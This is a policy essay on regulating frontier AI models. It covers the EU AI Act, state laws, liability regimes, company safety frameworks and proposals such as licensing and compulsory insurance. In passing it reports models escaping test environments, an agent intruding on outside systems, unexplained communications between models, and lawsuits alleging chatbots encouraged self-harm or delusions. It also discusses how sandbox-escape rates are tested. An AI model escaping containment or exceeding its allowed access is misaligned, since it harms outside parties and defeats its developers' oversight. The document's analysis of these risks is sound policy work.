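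These incidents exposed a weakness in the AI Act. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, calls this a structural loophole. The Commission disagrees, and told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run.

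Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office can use its powers before a model's release. Even if the Commission is right about the duties, its strongest remedy, ordering a company to withdraw a model from sale, achieves nothing if the company never sold the model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested that regulators could instead restrict a model's internet access until its developer had fixed the problem.

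Uber's test car in Tempe raised the same difficulty, since it killed someone years before Uber had a self-driving service to sell. Arizona's governor could at least suspend testing on the state's roads, but an AI model under test can do harm without using public roads if its developer has failed to cut off its internet access.

The AI Office has so far used its power to request information. In August it sent requests to more than 30 providers, and those whose models carry systemic risk had to answer additional questions, according to Mätzler. It then sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. This account comes from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

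*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked for more information, including how the two companies had changed their security and safety practices. The Commission has not published the answers, which could show whether engineers now build stronger barriers around a model before testing it.

#### California, New York and Washington

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Before releasing a model, they must publish a report on it, including a summary of their risk assessment. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally and report critical safety incidents to it within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

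The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 26 minutes. The penalty alone would hardly persuade such a company to delay a profitable release, but a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules might also hurt it in court.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed that prohibition and brought the act closer to California's law. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, who will have 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois has moved further towards regulating work before release, with an AI safety law that either development or deployment can trigger, according to 虎嗅网.

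The federal government has no comparable powers. An executive order in June 2026 invited developers to give national security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities, but the agencies cannot approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration finished the testing framework in August but still had not released it in September. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the tests measure or what result would worry the government.

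In October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The force may help agencies work together, but a president cannot create a power to license AI models by announcing a task force.

States may also lose some of the power they have. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, since an executive order alone cannot displace a state statute. In June 2026, two House members, one from each party, proposed federal duties on catastrophic risk together with a three-year ban on state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory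 Standard*. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

A September Senate draft would go much further. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Congress has passed neither proposal, and Democrats won both chambers in November, so a different majority will decide what happens next. A developer planning a model for late 2027 cannot know whether it will face state reporting rules, a federal block, or neither.

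### Who pays when a model causes harm

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers chatbots as well as the software in cars. If a chatbot tells someone to take a dangerously wrong dose of a drug and they are injured, they must prove that the software was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that the developer was careless. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses.

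The new rules apply only to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under them, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law. A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that it never put the product on the market. Gori told Soares that for an AI model, this defense raises the question of whether "I didn't want this to happen" should be enough, or whether regulators should examine what the developer did to prevent it.

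The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people who needed to prove fault by making evidence easier to get and letting courts presume, in some cases, that a developer's breach of duty had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on each country's law.

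In the United States, negligence law already applies to AI developers. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical company that asks its model to write a computer worm, which then escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. They thought existing law could plausibly hold the company liable for inadequate precautions. Two years later, the OpenAI agent's intrusion also started inside a developer's test environment.

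A company may be found negligent even if it took as much care as its competitors. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court compared the price of a radio with the value of the cargo lost and found the owner at fault. By the same reasoning, published safety standards can influence a negligence case even if no statute requires them.

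Victims still face serious obstacles. If a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Courts may also decide that the criminal's misuse was unforeseeable, which would normally protect the developer. The limit in Shavell's model applies too, because the largest disasters could cost more than a developer owns. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that lawsuits are a useful supplement to regulation but a poor replacement for it.

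#### Is a chatbot a product?

American courts have mostly treated software as a product only when it was part of a physical one. A lawsuit by Megan Garcia was an early test of whether they would treat chatbots differently. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to fictional characters. She sued the company and Google that October.

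In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in a conversation. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the Constitution. Engineers can use the distinction between design and ideas to some extent, since age checks and crisis warnings look like product design and a chatbot's opinions do not. It is much less clear how to classify a model's learned tendency to agree with a distressed user.

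The judge also let Garcia pursue claims against Google as the alleged supplier of a component. DuPont had faced similar claims over jaw implants and responded by leaving the market. Google can do more than DuPont could, because a supplier can change how its model behaves.

Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. Van der Merwe and colleagues had warned that settlements slow the development of case law. The ruling may influence other judges but does not bind them.

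Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that OpenAI had rushed its safety testing to release the model before a competitor. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Adam had misused the product. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had strengthened his delusions. Adams was not the user, so no terms of service or on-screen warning could have protected her.

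Some products changed soon after the suits. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations that November. Character.AI lost part of its business by making this change, so the change is stronger evidence than a new policy document would be. But in the same few months, federal regulators opened an inquiry into chatbots for children and California passed a law on companion chatbots, so the lawsuits may not have been the main cause.

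### What developers promise in their safety frameworks

Leading developers have tied their release decisions to internal thresholds since 2023, as Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. The frameworks differ in detail but work in much the same way:

1. The developer defines a dangerous ability, such as giving someone with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon.
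2. Its engineers test for that ability during development and before release, often with some safeguards removed to find out what the model can do without them.
3. If the model reaches the threshold, or they cannot rule it out, they add protections. These may include filters that block dangerous requests and stronger security against theft.
4. Senior managers decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

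The Defense Department's safety method leaves that last decision to an outside "appropriate authority". Here the developer is its own authority.

The second step also depends heavily on judgement. Suppose a model fails in all 300 attempts to break out of a sealed computer. If the attempts are independent, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its success rate is below 1 per cent, using the same arithmetic as for crash-free drone flights. But at a rate just below 1 per cent, a million attempts could produce nearly 10,000 escapes. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 failed attempts in a row, in tests that resemble real use.

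Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that developers make choices such as when to stop testing by their own criteria, and that nobody compels them to disclose them as choices. The AI Office may therefore receive complete test results without learning why the company stopped there.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan make a related criticism in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their frameworks, but the research behind these mostly tries to justify a finished model at the time of release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, not only because it passed its tests. The incidents of summer 2026 support their criticism, since the harm happened before any release.

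#### Before and after the legal duties

Frameworks have changed in different directions under legal duties. In September 2025, a month after the EU duties began, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. It also extended its safety case reviews from public launches to some large internal uses of models that could speed up AI research. The extension made its commitment stricter and covered part of the work that Feakins and colleagues had found missing.

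OpenAI had loosened its framework earlier, in April 2025. The new version allowed it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Competition explains this clause more directly than the EU duties do, although those duties were less than four months away.

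The rules partly explain this mixture. The AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and signatories to the voluntary Code of Practice agree to do so under a written framework. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish but does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Legally enforcing a company's promises can make its documents more reliable, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less.

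### The pause that Anthropic gave up

Anthropic's original policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to stop training more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. This was one of the industry's strongest voluntary commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its unilateral commitments to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promises regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals.

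Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Time magazine that stopping would help nobody if competitors carried on. Anthropic also argued that tests often gave ambiguous results, that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards by itself. Kaplan's argument is hard to dismiss, because if Anthropic stopped and a less careful company took its customers, the world might face the same danger with less safety research.

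Critics answered that a promise to pause is most useful when it is hard to keep. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, worried that risks could rise gradually, with no clear point at which someone would warn of them. In November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

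Anthropic's promise lasted about two and a half years, and the company is not known to have stopped a training run because of it. Its removal is a useful test of voluntary rules because it came when competition was intense, which is when an outside observer would most want the promise to hold. DJI dropped most of its voluntary no-fly zones in the United States just as freely.

SB 53 was already in force but did not prevent the change, because it lets developers revise their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons. Anthropic had prepared for the law by publishing a separate compliance framework in December 2025, leaving its older policy as a voluntary document. There is no evidence that fear of penalties led it to drop the pause, but the two documents show how a company can separate its legal duties from its more ambitious promises.

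### A lawsuit over slowing down together

If no company wants to pause alone, the companies could agree to pause together. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a pause so that safety research could catch up. The leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the idea, as did Elon Musk, according to Soares.

On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work didn't have to wait for one. The Associated Press reported both positions in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

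The subscribers have to prove an agreement. Under a 2007 Supreme Court decision, it is not enough to allege that competitors behaved alike, and supporting the same idea in public is weaker evidence than behaving alike. An agreement to delay products would be riskier. In 1978 the Court ruled that a professional society could not defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition would lead to unsafe engineering and endanger the public. AI developers would probably have more trouble defending a joint pause than a shared test method, which leaves each company free to decide when to release.

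Most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Guidance could spare engineers from waiting years for a court to decide whether they may share details of a dangerous flaw or agree on a minimum test. Until regulators issue it, even a weak lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to keep engineers out of such discussions.

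### What changed in testing and release

The clearest changes in release practice came before any regulator could enforce them. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger security and extra filters because its tests could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent in July. Both companies adopted safeguards that no regulator had ordered, though they knew that EU duties would begin in August.

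In April 2026, two months after dropping its pause commitments, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, from general release. It gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix security flaws. Some people suspected a publicity stunt, but 虎嗅网 argues that the summer's intrusions showed the danger was real. Anthropic's weaker written promise therefore did not lead directly to a less cautious release.

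Testing offers less reassurance. According to safety experts cited by 虎嗅网, OpenAI staff noticed abnormal communications between models in May 2026 but let the training continue. The AI Act's duties had applied for nine months by then, but the AI Office could not yet enforce them. OpenAI also failed to file a required report that May after models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. A link in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* indicates that OpenAI did notify the EU about the Hugging Face intrusion.

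Missing incident reports would be an obvious place for the AI Office to begin enforcement, because they are easier to prove than inadequate testing. An open letter that Uuk describes asks that the EU itself check developers' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare. By early December, four months after the AI Office gained its powers, it was not known to have delayed or stopped any release.

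## Proposals to settle authority over frontier AI earlier

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed three plans for a regulator that could block dangerous AI models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would place the regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in force. Other proposals start with who pays for harm or what developers must disclose.

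An invented example helps to compare the proposals. A developer plans to release a model on 15 March. On 1 March, its testers find that the model can break into water utilities' control systems without expert help. If the developer launches anyway, criminals will use the model to cause $3 billion in damage, and nobody will recover much from them.

| Proposal | Who must be told | Who decides on the launch | Who pays the $3 billion |
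|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing with a safety case | The regulator | The regulator | Whoever the courts hold liable, unless the licensing law settles it |
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | The insurer | The developer, if an insurer will cover the launch | The insurer, then the developer, up to any legal cap |
| Negligence with protection for certified firms | The certifier | The developer | The developer if it was careless and has no protection; otherwise mostly the victims |
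| Disclosure, with liability left to the courts | The regulator and the public | The developer | Whoever the courts hold liable, perhaps years later |

### Permission before release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, although the executive order of June 2026 gave agencies no power to refuse a release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, has sponsors from both parties. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

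A regulator could base its decision on a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one for a widely available model. The example specifies who can use the model and with which safeguards, and sets a target, such as a chance below one in 10 million per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument is that the model is incapable of causing such an event, and the evidence is test results, expert opinion and reports from outsiders who tried to misuse the model.

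Tests alone could never demonstrate such a low probability, because that would take about 30 million trouble-free years by the same arithmetic that applies to crash-free drone flights. Most of the confidence has to come from the argument, and the discovery on 1 March refutes the argument that the model is incapable.

The engineers would have to argue instead that their safeguards work. They might add filters that block requests to attack a utility, and monitoring to catch users who get around the filters. They would then have to try to break these safeguards themselves, get an independent review and submit a new case. Two weeks would hardly be enough for this, and because a safety case starts by assuming the system is unsafe, they would have to delay the launch.

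Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI favour this approach for the highest-risk systems. They acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in other industries, though most practitioners consider them effective. Critics say safety cases can create false confidence, because a convincing case is hard to write and hard to review.

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer et al., 2023) opposes relying on rules set in advance. It points out that the draft EU AI Act required training data for high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete", which no real dataset is. Legislators later softened this to "to the best extent possible". A safety case avoids this kind of mistake because the developer chooses the methods, but the regulator then needs staff who can judge the developer's argument.

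### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Trout would make the developer alone liable, regardless of fault, for harm from a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that causes a catastrophe or easily could have. The law might define these events by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the use of certain weapons or damage to critical infrastructure. It would cap liability and require every frontier developer to carry insurance, much as the Price-Anderson Act requires of nuclear operators.

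In the example, the developer would have to tell its insurer about the discovery if the policy required it to report new risks. The insurer could raise the premium, demand better safeguards or refuse to cover the launch. It would have no power to license models, but a developer that could not legally operate without insurance would have to take its demands seriously.

Engineers would therefore spend part of the two weeks working with the insurer's specialists. Because there is no history of AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums, the insurer would have to model how an attack might unfold and what could stop it. Trout expects insurers to pool resources for such large risks. They could then fund safety research without worrying that a competitor would benefit for free.

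Insurance might also correct for developers' optimism. Suppose three developers estimate the expected harm from similar models at $50 million, $100 million and $200 million. The first is the most likely to launch, perhaps only because it has underestimated the danger. If an insurer charges all three $120 million, the first developer's low estimate no longer makes it more likely to launch. This works only if the insurer's estimate is better than the developer's, which would be hard to achieve for a capability discovered two weeks earlier.

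Strict liability also gives the developer less reason to avoid looking for problems. In a negligence case, a test result can prove that the developer knew about the danger, but under strict liability the developer pays for the harm whether or not it knew.

In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) also recommend strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some uses. Three of them work for the Japanese insurance group Aioi, which could gain business from such a rule. American courts could reach a similar result without a new statute, because they already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. But a developer can't know in advance whether a judge will put its model in that category.

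Weil and colleagues differ from Trout on the largest risks. They would expand punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, to cover catastrophes that nobody can insure. Suppose a type of failure causes a $1 trillion disaster once for every 1,000 small accidents, and the developer could pay only $50 billion. Courts could spread the remaining $950 billion across the damages for the small accidents, adding $950 million to each. The developer would then bear the full cost while it could still pay, but the courts would need a credible estimate of how often a small accident becomes a disaster.

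Trout thinks a cap much higher than about $200 billion would make developers less active without making them more careful. One objection to both proposals is that strict liability could delay useful products, as it does in Dawid and Muehlheusser's model of driverless cars.

### A duty of care with a certificate

A third approach would make developers liable only for failing to take reasonable care, and protect those that met a certified standard. The September Senate draft that Stan describes contains the first part, a duty of care. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and its original version offered certified developers a defence against injury claims. The non-profit Fathom backed the bill, which did not pass that year.

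With certification, engineers would know before deployment which tests to run and which records to keep, whereas negligence law normally leaves this unsettled until after an accident. According to Calfee and Craswell's model, this greater certainty should also reduce wasteful precautions taken mainly to impress a judge.

But the developer in the example might have received its certificate in February, before anyone found the dangerous capability. If the certificate still protects it in March, its safest legal course may be to launch on time and tell nobody. Without the certificate, launching with knowledge of the danger would be difficult to defend, because a court would ask whether a reasonable developer would have done so. The law would therefore have to end the protection when the developer learns something that undermines the certificate, and require it to inform the certifier at once.

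The case against this proposal is that victims would bear the losses from a certifier's mistakes. Certifiers that compete for developers' business may also be lenient. Some makers of hospital record systems allegedly cheated on certification tests even though the government ran the programme. Protection is easier to justify if the certifier examines the particular model thoroughly, as the FDA is supposed to do before granting a device the premarket approval that protects it from most injury claims.

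### Disclosure first, courts afterwards

The least intrusive proposal would require developers to disclose risks and leave the courts to decide who pays. One House bill would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits. It was one of 11 AI bills that had passed committee by September 2026, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

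In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed a three-year freeze on state AI laws that would also have required audits of leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected the proposal within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). By December, Trahan had moved on to the FRONTIER Act, which has no such freeze. The White House is also pressing for audits, and its "Super Intelligence Force" has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

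In the example, the developer would report the capability to the regulator, describe it in the model's public report and decide for itself whether to launch. An audit in January would have missed the problem. Engineers would have to run agreed tests and keep the results, but they would not have to fix what they found.

Disclosure would still help the utilities' lawyers, who could use it to prove that the developer knew of the danger. It might also help the utilities themselves, if the developer warned them privately in time to repair their systems. But a detailed public report could show criminals what to try, so the law would need to separate what developers publish from what they tell the regulator.

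Kretschmer and colleagues made an early case for regulating AI mainly through liability. They argued that liability would push companies to track the data they used and know how to retrain a system after a breach of the law. That would help companies correct a fault, but it would not have stopped the launch on 15 March.

### Should the duty fall on the model or the application?

Many companies build products on a model that someone else trained. Travel agencies, for example, might use one provider's model for their customer service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, lawmakers could make the agency, the provider or both responsible.

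*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider and several customers. The provider first invests in safety training, then bargains with each customer over the fee. The customers then add their own safety training before competing with one another. More training makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. In the basic version, only the customers pay for accidents, so the provider invests because a safer AI model earns a higher fee.

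Competition generally leads the provider's customers to invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little because its customers keep part of the benefit of a safer model.

Moving existing liability from the customers to the provider changes nobody's safety investment or profit. The provider simply charges a higher fee. Adding new liability has two opposing effects. Investment rises or falls with the product

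(value left after unavoidable costs) × (accident costs that safety training can reduce).

Suppose new liability raises the second term by 10 per cent. If it also lowers the first term by 5 per cent, the product rises by 4.5 per cent and the companies invest more, but if it lowers the first term by 15 per cent, the product falls by 6.5 per cent and they invest less. Liability therefore works best for accidents that engineers know how to prevent.

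If Tsoy is right, channelling liability to the developer may do more to help victims get paid than to make models safer. But Tsoy assumes that a liable provider also bargains with its customers over how much safety work they do. Hospitals that accepted "hold harmless" clauses took on their software vendors' liability but could not rewrite the software. Channelling would also matter more if customers were too poor to pay damages.

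Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, ask what happens if the law sets a minimum level of safety only for the application. In the simplest version of their model, a provider brings a product to safety level *s₀*, and a specialist then raises it to *s₁*. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the provider receives a share *δ* of the revenue. Their profits are

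provider: *δs₁ − s₀²*

specialist: *(1 − δ)s₁ − (s₁ − s₀)²*.

With no rule and an equal split, the provider and the specialist each add 0.25, so the final safety level is 0.50 and each earns 0.1875. Suppose the law requires the specialist to reach 0.40. The provider can then invest nothing, knowing that the specialist will still comply, and earn 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20. The specialist does all the work and earns only 0.04, which is still better than leaving the market. The rule therefore lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.40.

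That calculation keeps the revenue split fixed. In the paper's example, the two companies renegotiate the split. A minimum safety level of 0.49 then lowers safety only from 0.50 to 0.49, but it raises the provider's share of revenue to about 88 per cent and eliminates the specialist's profit.

Setting minimum levels for both companies can avoid this. If the provider must reach 0.50 and the specialist 1.00, safety doubles and each earns 0.25. Both companies want a safer product, but without the minimums neither can rely on the other to do its part.

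Tsoy finds that minimum safety levels for either side never reduce total safety investment, though very strict ones may drive companies out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The order of events may also matter, because the provider in Tsoy's model invests before negotiating its fee, while in Laufer and colleagues' model the companies agree on the split first and the provider can then cut back.

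Both models fit ordinary faults better than the water utility example. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and Laufer and colleagues assume that safety increases revenue. A customer who wants a travel chatbot gains nothing from a safeguard against attacks on water systems. Only the AI model's developer is likely to test for a capability that enables such attacks, so the developer should have the duty to find it.

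### Five objections

#### Nobody agrees on a safety standard

Frontier models have no agreed standard yet, but a regulator could judge applications case by case, as the FAA did for commercial drones when they had none. Buhl and colleagues argue that safety cases are most useful when experts cannot yet specify adequate precautions and developers know more than the regulator.

The drone waivers were slow, though, and other applicants learned little from them when outsiders could not check the evidence. An AI regulator should therefore publish the reasons for its decisions and any tests that are safe to share.

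#### Models change after release and have many uses

Medical software provides a partial answer. The FDA uses change control plans to approve a limited set of updates in advance. Buhl and colleagues' sketch similarly allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and supporting software, and for some further training. The developer has to write a new safety case once the model exceeds that allowance.

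Such limits are harder to apply to a general-purpose model. The FDA can check whether a patient monitor still detects 87 per cent of emergencies, but no single score measures performance in tutoring, programming and chemistry. It makes more sense for the developer to be responsible for abilities that are dangerous in any product, and the hospital or bank for its own use of the model. This division would follow Laufer and colleagues' advice to set duties at both levels.

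#### The harm may exceed everything a company owns

Nuclear power is the obvious precedent for insuring frontier AI. Its compulsory insurance and industry pool can pay for more harm than one operator could afford, and Trout expects governments to cover risks that private insurers can't. But the nuclear pool works because 95 reactors share the cost, whereas there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and one flaw might affect several of their models at once.

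Competition makes the problem worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two rivals racing to build human-level AI. Each loses *D* in a catastrophe, whichever one launched. When a developer compares launching first with letting its rival launch, *D* appears on both sides and cancels out, so even an enormous shared catastrophe gives neither developer a reason to wait.

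Making the company that launches pay privately restores the incentive, but in Tan's model the liability has to reach 2*D*, the total harm to both parties. Tan argues that the threat of liability could still deter a developer beforehand, because the developer can't tell whether a disaster would be survivable. The threat is weaker for a company that expects to go bankrupt long before paying 2*D*. For harm on this scale, the power to stop a launch is therefore much more reliable than liability afterwards.

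#### Nobody can recall open weights

Some developers publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and run it. If the developer in the example had done this, a withdrawal order in April would achieve nothing, because the developer would have as little control over later uses as DuPont had over what implant makers did with its plastic.

This is a good reason to require permission before release, at least for models with dangerous abilities. Liability might lead careful developers to stop publishing weights altogether, just as DuPont left the implant market, and users would lose harmless models too. A licensing system could block dangerous models and allow harmless ones, but one country's system can't keep a model off its citizens' computers if a foreign developer has already published it.

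Tsoy adds that customers who switch to an open model generally end up with a model that has less safety training in total, because they no longer benefit from a provider's continuing investment.

#### Early rules may protect the companies that already lead

Amazon could wait out the FAA's slow approvals more easily than a small drone company could. Rogers found that more new firms began making medical devices after the FDA relaxed its review.

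Defenders of early rules reply that very few companies can afford to train a frontier model anyway. Buhl and colleagues note that few developers would therefore have to write safety cases, and that those developers can afford to. Trout makes a weaker version of the point, citing researchers who expect the industry to produce natural monopolies regardless. If they are right, there is reason to be more concerned about competition.

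Lawmakers can exempt smaller companies, as California does for the main duties of its law, but a small company could build a dangerous model. A regulator might help newcomers with less risk than an exemption by publishing early what evidence it will accept. The FDA's guidelines may have helped makers of new heart devices in this way.
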